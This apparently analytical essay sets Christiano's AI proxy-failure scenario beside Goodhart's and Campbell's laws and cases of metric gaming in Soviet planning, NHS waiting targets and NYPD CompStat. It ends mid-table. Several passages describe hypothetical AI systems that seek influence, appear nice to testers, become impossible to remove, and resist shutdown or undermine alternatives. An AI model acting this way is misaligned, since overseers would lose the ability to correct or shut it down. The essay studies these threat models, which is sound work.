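# The AI proxy-optimization failure story and older critiques of institutions run by metrics

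## The AI failure story and the older laws about measurement

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, police departments use reported crimes as a proxy for crime, and investors use profit as a proxy for whether a company benefits its customers. Often nothing better is available. But once money or careers depend on the number, people find ways to improve it without advancing the goal, which critics call gaming. Economists and sociologists had written about the problem by the 1950s, and two "laws" from the 1970s, Goodhart's and Campbell's, stated it in general terms.

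The same problem became central to a forecast about artificial intelligence in 2019. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a catastrophe in which AI systems pursue proxies so well that people gradually lose the ability to steer their society. Christiano works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote the essay to counter the stock image of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. He remarked in parentheses that none of his concerns were novel. One-line summaries of the essay and the older laws tend to omit the details that determine how much of the story is old.

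### The proxy story, step by step

The first part of the essay, the proxy story, begins with two goals involving a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and use it to find what would persuade him. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the kind of society he hopes for, can't use these methods, because the election result won't show whether the help was any good. That person has to understand what they are doing and why it would turn out well, and new data will help only if they already know what to conclude from it.

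Christiano gave five pairs of this kind:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping that person work out what is true |
| Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing effective control over resources |

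Trial and error works in the left column because people soon learn whether each attempt worked. When a reader asked why AI should make any of this worse than human organizations already do, Christiano replied that machine learning mostly consists of two procedures: try many things and do more of what works, or consider many things and do the one that a model predicts will work. Both require a definition of "works" that can be checked. He granted that AI doesn't have to depend on such a definition, but he guessed that this dependence is what would go wrong in practice. He thought that getting past it would, in a real sense, require solving alignment.

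Easily measured goals already have an advantage, and machine learning widens it because a machine can test far more strategies than an office full of people can. Christiano wrote that machine learning will "amplify existing institutional and social dynamics" that already favor measurable goals. This claim matters most for a comparison with older research, because it treats the failure as one that institutions already have. In his account, people hold it in check by thinking and arguing about the future they want, and their arguments still affect what happens. As reasoning based on trial and error gets stronger, those arguments have less influence.

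In the story, people then give the machines proxies for their goals, and optimizing the proxies stops achieving the goals. Corporations end up making their profits mostly through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Investors want to use their profits to change the world, and their advisers manipulate them into believing they have. Law enforcement reduces complaints and raises the reported sense of security by hiding its failures and coercing citizens. Legislators appear to be solving problems because the public can no longer perceive the problems. In the last two examples, the people who might object also lose their means of finding out that the goal was missed.

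In the AI failure story, people at first notice when proxies fail, improve them, and add ad hoc rules against the worst abuses. But the system grows too complex for unaided human reasoning to repair, so repairs also come to rely on trial and error, which needs its own easily measured objective. Eventually, the combined efforts of millions of optimizers with simple goals work against large attempts at reform.

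There is no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses a problem and pushes for reforms that don't address it. States that slow the process down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people sincerely disagree, because people really are getting richer and the situation looks much like familiar corporate lobbying. Human values survive as one weak force among many. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In replies under the essay, he added that he did not expect machines to be killing people at this stage, and that the stage might look brief to an onlooker, perhaps lasting a few years. He focused on it because he thought it was the last period in which anyone could still have changed the outcome.

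The second part of the essay, the influence-seeking story, describes a different cause of failure. Training tries out enormous numbers of patterns of behavior and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own purposes would also score well, since a good score is a good way to get influence, so training has no obvious way to remove it. Testers who reward systems for seeming nice teach them to seem nice. Such systems make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures, and the systems that survive are too sophisticated to remove. Christiano calls this ending a "bang" and the other story's ending a "whimper". He saw no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy.

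### Goodhart, Campbell, Strathern

Writers on AI usually treat the proxy story as an example of Goodhart's law, but Goodhart was discussing monetary policy, and the wording they use is often not his. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own account of the episode, each country naturally picked the definition of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income and prices. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some general loosening, but they could not so easily explain why, in most countries, the breakdown was worst for the definition that the central bank had picked.

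Goodhart made his remark that year at a conference in Sydney, and the Reserve Bank of Australia printed the paper in its 1976 conference volume. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart later described this as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also acknowledged that it was related to the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that people change their behavior when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy mislead under the new one. That can happen without any cheating, but Goodhart also described a mechanism that involves cheating, which popular versions leave out. Authorities who have set a target want to be seen to meet it, and may ignore manipulation of the figures by the people they regulate.

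Campbell came to the subject from evaluating American social programs. His law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. He pointed to Chicago, where people trusted the census and suspected the vote count, even though officials took elaborate precautions with the vote and hardly any with the census. Campbell thought people were right, because votes decided jobs and money, while the census had until recently decided almost nothing.

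Campbell illustrated the second half of his law with the Vietnam War. American commanders had introduced the "body count", a tally of enemy dead left on the battlefield, as a conservative replacement for wildly inflated estimates. Once the army began to judge battalions by it, having bodies to count became a military goal in its own right, and Campbell traced the massacre at My Lai to that pressure. This is a lot to attribute to one statistic, and he admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

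The best-known version of Goodhart's law is also the shortest: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart quotes this as Marilyn Strathern's restatement of his idea. Strathern (1997), an anthropologist, was writing in *‘Improving ratings’* about the spread of audit through British universities. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin, whose work she cited, with the reformulation and Strathern with making it popular.

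These are three different claims. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), David Manheim separates the two older ones by subject. Campbell, who seems to have made his claim first, was concerned with participants who exploit a metric, and Goodhart with inferences that fail when the rules change. Campbell's law is a matter of degree, so it predicts that an indicator will stay fairly reliable if little depends on it, but Strathern's sentence has no degrees and, on its own, is only about the quality of the measure. A central bank with a useless statistic has lost some information, whereas Campbell's soldiers did terrible things in pursuit of theirs. The proxy story belongs with the second half of Campbell's law, because although its police force hides its failures, what it does to citizens to keep complaints down is worse.

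### Four ways a proxy can fail

A proxy can diverge from its goal in quite different ways. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant requires only an imperfect measure. Suppose every job applicant has a true value *G* and a measurement error *E*, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). The employer sees only the measure, *M* = *G* + *E*. One applicant scores 4, a score that about one in 430 applicants will match or beat. What true value should the employer expect this applicant to have?

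The answer is 2. *G* and *E* have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so once *M* is known to be 4, their expected values must be equal. Those values add up to 4, so each is 2. The true value varies around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The applicant is almost certainly better than average but worse than the score, because selecting for a high score selects for both ability and luck.

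An employer who holds out for an 8 should expect a 4. The shortfall and the expected quality have both doubled, and choosing the top scorer is still the best policy. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove a general version for normally distributed goals and errors. When the two are independent and equally variable, the expected goal rises half as fast as the cutoff, without limit, even though the correlation between measure and goal shrinks toward zero among the cases above the cutoff. They call this the benign form of the law. In their other main result, the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, and large errors tend to go with low true values. The expected goal then falls toward zero as the cutoff rises. Whether hard selection on a proxy is disappointing or ruinous can therefore depend on the errors at extreme scores, where there are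 few cases to learn from.

In the extremal variant, which concerns the same region, a relationship that held over the ordinary range may stop holding. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so that measured wind speed no longer predicts damage as it did. A straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve fails beyond that stretch in much the same way. The employer could not rely on the rule of halving the score for an applicant who scores 8, however well the rule had been tested on applicants between −2 and 2.

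In the causal variant, someone acts on the system instead of choosing from it. An engineer who uses a wind map to place windmills changes the wind if he builds enough of them. A teacher who alters grades raises *M* without changing *G*. Drilling students in general test-taking skills is a subtler case, because it may raise scores on two tests while making each a poorer guide to the other.

The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals, and Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here. Their standard illustration is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British paid for dead cobras and some residents began breeding them.

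Goodhart returned to this variant in 2023. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a formula to honest past data and then publishes it. Suppose the formula produces a credit score and gives some input a weight *b*, and faking that input by an amount *a* costs the applicant (*c*/2)*a*². The applicant gains *ba* from the faking, so the best amount to fake is *b*/*c*, which raises the score by *b*²/*c* with no change in creditworthiness. If the statistician knows *c*, subtracting *b*²/*c* from everyone's score makes the predictions as good as before. But applicants keep faking, because anyone who stopped would still have the *b*²/*c* subtracted. Correcting a measure can therefore restore its accuracy while people still waste effort on manipulation that no longer fools anyone.

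*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the fourfold scheme, objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use. The first objection looks right. In the example of the job applicants, nobody applied any pressure, and a score of 4 meant the same thing before and after the employer started choosing. The scheme is still useful for the proxy story because the story involves all four variants. Machines that search more strategies go further into the tail, past the range anyone has observed, and their actions change the world. The firms and officials who depend on the results also have aims of their own. A year before Christiano's essay, Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that the size of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they thought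 AI made them especially critical.

### Why the mistake might stay

These laws don't imply that anyone gets stuck with a bad measure. A central bank whose target fails can choose another one, and an army can stop counting bodies. The proxy story also needs lock-in, a state of affairs that people can no longer reverse, even when they see that it is bad. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, noticed that the essay had not explained lock-in in much detail. The proxy story does not have AI kill everyone, so it counts as a permanent catastrophe only if the bad arrangement lasts, and it was not obvious why it would. Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could cause lock-in.

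Short-term incentives make each actor better off continuing to use these systems, whatever they would all prefer together. A police chief may know that the department's predictive software treats some groups unfairly, but if the department drops it, the reported crime rate may go up and the chief's career will suffer. People who profit from the proxies will also work to capture the regulators. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, after the troubles over user data and viral misinformation in the 2016 election. It can also be unclear whether a system is doing harm, because its defenders will have excellent figures, the same ones the machines are improving, while its critics may have only a feeling that life is not as good as it could be.

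Those three mechanisms explain delay, and Clarke relied on two more to explain permanence. The first is dependency. Hardly anyone would switch off electricity even if research showed tomorrow that it would make the distant future worse, and a society that had closed most of its medical and law schools because machines did the work would have few people left to take the work back. The second is opposition from the AI systems themselves. Part of this is passive, because people see less reason to interfere as every published statistic improves. The opposition can also be active, because a system that scores points for keeping complaints low stands to lose points if someone shuts it down. How far it would go depends on its scope. A narrow police system that has until the end of the day to minimize complaints might offer better protection to people who do not complain. A more general system could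 divide its opponents or cut funding for research into alternatives.

Clarke looked for precedents and found three. Climate change shows the first three mechanisms at work, although in that case physics makes the damage irreversible. The adoption of farming may have made life worse for thousands of years, yet farming peoples outnumbered and displaced their neighbors, and their descendants could not have fed themselves by going back to hunting. He considered the colonization of New Zealand the closest match. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools, partly because tribes without guns faced devastation from tribes that had them. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the settlers were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

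This evidence is only suggestive. Clarke called it far from decisive and suggested that someone look for cases where the same mechanisms had failed to produce lock-in. The New Zealand case also fits the proxy story less well, because the British wanted land from early on and nobody had given them a target that later diverged from its purpose. They look more like the influence-seekers in Christiano's second part than like machines maximizing a number someone gave them. Clarke also left open how bad a locked-in world would be, with possibilities ranging from the slow extinction of humanity to fairly worthwhile lives in a universe that people mostly do not get to use.

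Four of the five mechanisms, and the passive half of the fifth, could operate in an institution with no AI. Metric-driven institutions can therefore serve as a partial test of the proxy story, provided that the same four questions are asked about each case.

1. Who or what optimizes? A clerk who shades a form knows what the form was for, tries a handful of tricks and may feel ashamed. A ranking algorithm can try millions of options and has no such scruple.

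2. What is lost? It may be only the accuracy of a statistic. It may be the goal, or the ability of the people affected to tell that the goal is slipping.

3. How is the gap found? Often somebody has an audit measure, a second measure with nothing riding on it. Suppose the employer in the earlier example scores the applicants again with a fresh, independent error. Those who got a 4 the first time will average 2, and the inflation is in plain view. This works only as long as nobody has a reason to game the second score.

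4. What corrects it? Somebody has to have the power to change or drop the target, and also a reason to. Goodhart's observation about authorities who like to be seen meeting their targets is a warning that the two may not go together.

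## Central targets in the Soviet economy and in English hospitals

The Soviet economy is the nearest precedent for a whole economy run on proxies. For about sixty years, the state set output targets for its enterprises and rewarded managers who met them. English hospitals worked under a much milder version of this system in the early 2000s. Scotland did not adopt it, so economists could compare English results with Scottish ones.

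### Plans in tons and plans in rubles

In principle, planners in Moscow worked out how much of each good the country needed and divided the total among ministries, which divided their shares among factories, but there were far too many goods to plan each one separately. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), a series of blog posts, puts the number of identifiable goods at 12 million, of which the annual plan balanced supply against use for fewer than 30,000. The plan covered millions of others only through totals for broader categories. With a single total for men's footwear, every factory could meet its target and the country could still end up with too many casual shoes and too few work boots.

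*Allocation under Dictatorship*, Gregory and Harrison's (2005) survey of archival research done after 1991, reports that the binding targets for Soviet enterprises in the Stalin years were in rubles, not in the tons and square meters of popular accounts. The government might announce a target for steel in tons, but most enterprises made too many different things to add up in any unit except rubles. Planners valued the output at fixed prices so that the total would rise only if production did.

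A factory could also raise the ruble value of its output by changing the product. Suppose a plant has to make 10 million rubles' worth of machines at a plan price of 10,000 rubles each, or 1,000 machines. If it introduces a "new" model with a plan price of 12,500 rubles, it can fulfill the plan with 800. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (Harrison 1998) describes how producers inflated the plan prices of new products in this way under a system that planners called the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". The government abolished the system in 1950 but soon reinstated it with a new base year.

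In one archival case that illustrates the problem, the managers of a Soviet aircraft factory were reprimanded in 1934 for poor-quality work, then rewarded days later for fulfilling the plan as measured in rubles.

### The ratchet, the threshold and output distortion

Gwyn Bevan, a professor of management science, and Christopher Hood, a professor of government, drew on the literature about the Soviet economy to understand English hospitals. Their paper *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) lists three kinds of gaming that historians had documented in the Soviet economy: ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortion.

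The ratchet comes from planners' habit of setting each year's target a little above the previous year's output. Suppose a factory can make at most 125 units a year, its first target is 100, and each later target is 3 percent above the previous year's output. A manager who makes 125 units in the first year gets the bonus, but then faces a target of almost 129, which the factory can't reach. A manager who makes 105 and then only just meets each later target gets the bonus six years running. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove, who wrote in 1958 that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

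The incentive to hold back affects only managers who expect to still be in the job next year, and economists have debated how strong it was. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues model a manager who gets a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it, and they dispute the conventional view that such a manager will always hold back.

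A threshold effect appears when most of the reward comes at the target itself. Anyone below the target has a reason to improve, while anyone well above it can let performance slip without penalty, so results crowd toward the target. Gregory and Harrison quote an exchange that fits this pattern. The minister of heavy industry asked how his enterprises had managed to fulfill their plans with only half the supplies they had requested. An official who had looked into it answered that they had fulfilled 102 percent of the plan with 40 percent of the supplies, and 103 percent the year before, again with 40 percent. These totals don't show where any one factory stopped, and the ratchet would produce much the same figures, but they do show that the enterprises had asked for far more than they needed.

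Bevan and Hood point out that fixing either of these problems makes the other worse. Planners can stop good factories from coasting at a common target by basing each factory's target on its own past results, but that strengthens the ratchet. If they go back to one target for all factories, the good ones can coast again.

Output distortion means hitting a target by sacrificing something it leaves out, usually quality or usefulness. When planners set the target for plate glass in square meters, managers made the glass too thin, according to Merchants and Mechanics. By the 1980s Soviet industry used more than a million sizes and shapes of rolled steel. The state judged each steel plant by the weight of its output, according to a companion post. Planners could give a plant only a range of sizes, so a plant that was short of its target had good reason to make the heaviest sizes in that range.

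The best-known story of this kind is a joke about a nail factory that meets a target in tons by making one giant nail. Other stories are told as fact. Education Next's *Education Reforms Should Obey Campbell's Law* describes chandeliers so heavy that they pulled down ceilings and car factories that met their quotas with cars without engines, but gives no source for either. Such stories may have some basis, but they make the system sound stupider than it was. The aircraft factory is better evidence because its managers made real aircraft, and their superiors paid the bonus even though they knew the work was bad.

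### Why the planners could not fix it

Stalin knew about the problem and often complained in his letters about "paper fulfillment". The archives contain records of a reform experiment from 1932, although historians used to think that officials began to propose serious reforms only after Stalin's death in 1953.

Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran Soviet industry, had decided by 1931 that enterprises should make contracts with one another and fund themselves from what their customers paid. A supplier that failed to deliver would get no money and would have to find its own way to pay its workers. At the end of 1932 he canceled the central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries and told producers and users to arrange supply themselves, and both panicked. The equipment makers had no instructions for choosing among customers and were criminally liable if they refused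 an order. The customers, no longer limited, tried to order vastly more than before but managed to place only a small fraction of those orders. Ordzhonikidze called a conference in Moscow to match supply with demand, but in the spring of 1933 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had the most radical reformers dismissed.

Gregory and Harrison, following the historian R. W. Davies, give three reasons for the failure. Stalin and his prime minister, Molotov, regarded money and cost accounting as temporary expedients. The panic seemed to prove them right. And the state was investing so heavily in 1932 that requiring enterprises to pay their way may have been incompatible with its aims. The episode also shows that dropping a bad measure can remove something useful along with it. The country used the targets to ration scarce equipment, and when Ordzhonikidze took away the central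 plan, it had no other way of doing so in place.

The stalemate continued after Stalin's death. Managers expected their superiors to interfere and to confiscate any savings, so they hoarded materials and hid capacity, and their superiors interfered when they saw the hoarding. Lecture slides by Grigoriadis list two later attempts to get managers to reveal what their factories could really produce, "counter-planning" and a "New Soviet Incentive Scheme". Neither could work unless managers trusted the planners not to use that information against them the following year.

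Every body that supervised Soviet enterprises had a stake in the same success indicators, so supervisors often deliberately overlooked gaming and sometimes encouraged it. Goodhart's point that authorities like to be seen meeting their targets applied here to the entire chain of command.

### Targets and terror in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) provides most health care in Britain and pays for it out of taxes. For decades it rationed non-emergency surgery by making people wait. In the early 1990s some waited more than two years. Tony Blair's Labour Party made shorter waits one of its five main pledges in the 1997 election. In 2000 his government announced that by March 2001 no one in England should be waiting more than 18 months for hospital admission, and that this limit would fall in steps to six months by the end of 2005.

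From 2001 the government also published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, an organization that runs hospitals or ambulances in an area. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, but a few "key targets", including waiting times, counted most. Managers could lose their jobs if their trust did badly, and got more freedom from central control if it did well. Bevan and Hood called this approach "targets and terror" and compared it, only half jokingly, with the Soviet system.

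The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had been there for more than a year, compared with 10 percent of patients on lists in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

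Bevan and Hood then looked for the three Soviet effects. They found the least evidence for the ratchet, and their one clear example came from cost targets in the 1990s. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes the waiting-time policy as "ratcheting", since the maximum wait kept falling and reached 18 weeks in 2008. But the government had announced the early steps years ahead, so hospitals weren't given harder targets for doing well.

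Threshold effects appeared in the ambulance service, which had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Trusts aimed to meet the target but not exceed it. There were strong allegations that some met it by moving depots from the countryside into towns, leaving rural patients to wait longer.

There was much more output distortion, some of it close to plain falsification:

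- In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. A graph of the times had a spike just at eight minutes and a gap after it.
- Some emergency departments kept patients outside in ambulances until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other people needed.
- Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to move an emergency patient from a trolley to a bed. Some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
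- One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Twenty-five patients lost their sight over two years, and this is probably an underestimate.

By 2006 Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. When a trust reported that it had met its targets, ministers could not tell whether all was well, whether care not covered by the targets had suffered, whether the trust had met the target as written without achieving its purpose, or whether someone had altered the figures.

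### What happened to the waits

Carol Propper, an economist, and her co-authors found a way to get further. Until 1999 London set health policy for both England and Scotland. Then Scotland got its own government, which kept a gentler set of waiting targets with no real penalties. If the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, the effect of the English regime is

(England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before).

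Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared 1997–99 with 2000–04 and left out the year of the changeover. It used three sets of data because the two governments counted patients differently. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used hospital records to see what else had changed.

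| Outcome | England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Share of the list waiting over 6 months | down about 20% |
| Share waiting over 9 months | down about 35% |
| Share waiting over 12 months | down about 60% |
| Average wait of treated patients | down 13 days |
| Wait at the 90th percentile | down 55 days |
| Non-emergency admissions | up 11% |
| Emergency admissions and length of stay | no significant change |
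| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | down 0.33 percentage points |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | down 2.1 percentage points |

Nearly all of the 13-day relative difference in average waits comes from Scotland, where the average rose by 12 days while the English average hardly moved, apart from a slight trend common to both. At the 90th percentile, Scottish waits rose by 48 days and English waits fell by about 7. The size of the estimate therefore depends on the assumption that, without the targets, English waits would have lengthened as Scottish ones did. Propper and colleagues support this assumption by noting that trends in Wales and Northern Ireland were similar to Scotland's. A separate comparison with Wales in *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) also supports it, and an earlier version of that paper also found that the targets reduced waits. The longest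 waits, which the policy was meant to reduce, fell in England in absolute terms.

A target for hip replacements and cataracts is unlikely to have saved heart-attack patients, and hospitals under more pressure from the target had neither more deaths nor fewer. The policy therefore seems to have done no harm large enough to affect death rates.

To look for gaming, Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients whose waits would exceed the target unless they were treated within the quarter. An increase of one percentage point in that share led the average hospital to admit about 40 more patients a quarter, remove 14 more from the list without treating them, and suspend 8 more, which stopped their waiting time from being counted. Some of the removals were surely overdue, since lists contain people who have died, recovered or gone elsewhere.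 The researchers could not identify the removed patients, so they could not check what became of them.

Propper and colleagues concluded that the suspensions and removals probably did little harm, but they conceded that their quality measures were crude and covered only patients who got treatment, which would have excluded the 25 people who went blind. Still, many of the predicted abuses did not appear. Waits did not bunch just under the maximum, and there was no clear sign that hospitals had delayed urgent cases to make room for people near the deadline. The share of admissions in a category exempt from the target rose by 9 percentage points relative to Scotland, but the rise began before the policy and was unrelated to the pressure on individual hospitals.

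Scotland had weak penalties for missing targets but a more flattering waiting-time statistic than England, whereas Campbell's law leads one to expect more distortion where more is at stake. The Scottish government reported that almost nobody had waited more than 12 months, which was true by its own definition. That definition left out patients with special codes, for instance because they had turned down a date or a doctor had judged their case low priority. In December 2002, almost 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, and the published figure excluded 28 percent of them. Under the English rules, Scotland would have missed its target.

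### Has anything like this happened before?

The Soviet Union shows that proxies can govern most of an economy, which a skeptic about the proxy story might doubt, though their control was less complete than its reputation suggests. Any superior could change a plan at any time, and some enterprises operated for years without one. A good manager was supposed to get results "at any price", which in practice meant trading illegally for materials that the plan had failed to supply, and such workarounds helped keep the economy going. Planners often relied on intuition. One supply official explained that he would give 100 units to one branch and 90 to another, then reverse the amounts the next quarter and see what happened, but he had no reliable measure of which allocation had worked better.

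Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected for a different reason: he thought that most key institutions are nearly invulnerable to over-optimization. Since voters and politicians can barely influence the police, the army or the bureaucracy as it is, he saw little chance that outside pressure would make such bodies hand control to machines that optimize for numbers. The ambulance service's record partly supports him. Its target of reaching 75 percent of emergencies within eight minutes dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts reached only 40 percent in time, apparently without much consequence. When the government made the same target count heavily toward star ratings in 2002–03, however, the worst trust in the country got to nearly 70 percent within the year, according to the reported figures. The NHS, which employs about 1.2 million people, was therefore invulnerable at most until people's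 jobs depended on meeting the target.

Stalin's economy is in some ways better evidence for Ngo's view. Even extreme coercion did not make people obey. Managers overlooked lateness and absence to keep their workers' goodwill, and local police sheltered young people who had deserted their factories. In 1947 eight ministries recorded almost a third of a million workers leaving their jobs illegally, and courts convicted fewer than 55,000. This resistance depended on large numbers of people protecting one another, so it offers little reassurance about an institution where machines do most of the work.

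### The same four questions

In both cases the optimizers were people, and they differed in their motives and honesty. Bevan and Hood sort them into "saints", who share the goal and report their own failures, "honest triers", who share it and neither report their failures nor cheat, "reactive gamers", who share it but will game a target if they have reason to, and "rational maniacs", who don't share it at all. Studies found that between 7 and 33 percent of the English organizations they examined had gamed their figures. Bevan and Hood worried that this share would grow as honest managers learned that honesty put them at a disadvantage, but the evidence was too patchy to show whether it did.

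Under these targets, people mostly got worse goods and services, and some patients in England suffered more serious harm. But people could still tell that something was wrong. A man who couldn't buy work boots knew it, however much footwear was produced in total. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Blair that her doctor's office wouldn't book appointments more than 48 hours ahead because of a target for seeing patients within that time. Blair had apparently not heard of this. In Christiano's story, people would never have formed the equivalent complaint, or nobody would have believed it.

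England also had audit measures, though nobody had planned them as a system. Surveys of patients were the most useful. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients said so. The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier, so there was real progress despite the gap. In 2002 auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood wanted regular audits of the data, random inspections and some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure and when. Progress abroad gave the Soviet leadership one yardstick that its own managers couldn't manipulate. Gregory and Harrison observe that the leadership's decisions about military technology that look wise in retrospect often relied on foreign information.

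English ministers could change the targets and were answerable to voters, who could see how long they waited. Ministers had less reason to look closely at good news, and Bevan and Hood thought the system was moving toward less checking of the data, even as the government prepared to abolish star ratings. In the Soviet Union, nobody outside the hierarchy could force a change, and people inside it had tried and failed since 1932. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, argues that heavy coercion can keep such a system stable with high output, and that the Soviet system did not look unstable until it collapsed. Clarke had asked for cases in which the forces behind lock-in had failed to make it permanent. The Soviet system is one, though it took about sixty years to collapse. On Harrison's account, a wave of strikes in 1989 by workers whose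 labor the state could not replace set off the collapse.

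## Crime statistics in the New York police

In one of his five pairs, Christiano contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. The New York Police Department (NYPD) has judged its commanders largely by reported crime since 1994, when it introduced a management system called CompStat. Other forces copied the system, and by 2011 four fifths of the 166 American police agencies that answered a survey were using something similar. Clarke cites CompStat as a case in which chasing a proxy may have done more harm than good.

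### The charts and the meetings

Jack Maple, a subway policeman, came up with the idea for CompStat. In the late 1980s his squad drew every subway station on 55 feet of paper covering its office walls and marked each robbery with a dot colored by time of day. Reply All's *#127 The Crime Machine, Part I* (2018), a podcast history of the system, describes how the charts showed a wave of purse snatchings on a single train line in the afternoons, which ended when Maple caught one man. Felonies in the subway fell 30 percent in two years, and a new police commissioner, William Bratton, made Maple his deputy.

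Maple complained that the NYPD ignored most crime. In Manhattan, it would not investigate a burglary of less than $10,000. On his first night in the job, the operations desk told him all was quiet, and he learned of six homicides only by asking borough by borough. He therefore made every precinct count every crime, every day. Critics later blamed this system for hiding crimes.

The most important figures, which the department still posts every week, were for seven "index crimes". THE CITY (2026), a local news site, lists these as murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny (theft of $1,000 or more) and car theft. At regular meetings in police headquarters, commanders stood in front of a screen showing their figures while Maple and other senior officers questioned them. Maple's early questions were about police work. When a commander blamed a rise in robberies on heroin,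 Maple asked who was selling it and whether anyone had questioned the addicts. Commanders without good answers faced humiliation in front of their peers and some lost their jobs, and a few commanders vomited before the meetings.

### Fewer crimes on paper

Most index crimes resemble a less serious offense that does not count toward the index. In Eterno, Verma and Silverman's *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (2014), a retired officer recalls a clear robbery being recorded as a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanors. Others recall thefts being recorded as lost property, or a commander suggesting that a burglary was really a trespass. A theft of goods worth $1,100 drops out of the index if someone values them at $900, and one retiree describes pricing stolen shop stock at wholesale to keep thefts out of the index.

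A simpler way to keep a crime out of the statistics was to have no report of it. Researchers told The New York Times that some precinct commanders or their aides went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. Officers also asked victims for receipts or made them come to the station house. One retiree mentioned shredding the reports of victims who had no insurance, presumably because no insurer would request them.

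Comparing each year with the last makes all this hard to stop. FlowingData's *The Crime Machine* (2018) quotes a passage of the podcast in which a commander who fakes his figures gets promoted, and his successor has to beat "the number that a cheater had set". Suppose a precinct has 1,000 index crimes every year, and its commanders need to report a 5 percent fall each time. After nine years the reported figure is 630. No commander has had to cut more than 5 percent from the figure he inherited, but a new one who recorded everything would have to announce a 59 percent rise in crime. The Soviet ratchet gave managers a reason to hold back real output, whereas this one gives commanders a stronger reason each year to underreport crime, even if they had no part in the earlier cheating.

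### What retired officers reported

The main evidence on how common this was comes from two surveys by John Eterno, a retired NYPD captain turned criminologist, and Eli Silverman, a professor of criminal justice. In the first, from 2008, 157 of 309 retired officers ranked captain or above were aware of changes to crime reports. This is weak evidence of fraud, since some reports need correcting. City Journal's *Compstat and Its Enemies*, which is hostile to the study, notes that 22.5 percent of the 160 who answered a follow-up question thought the changes were ethical. But 53.8 percent thought they were highly unethical.

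The NYPD objected that the survey had not asked about personal experience. In March 2012 Eterno and Silverman therefore emailed 4,069 retirees of all ranks and asked whether they had "personal knowledge" of manipulation. They got 1,962 replies, of which the 2014 paper uses 1,770. It groups them by date of retirement, with pressure from management on a scale of 1 to 10:

| | Retired 1981–93 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–12 |
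|---|---|---|---|
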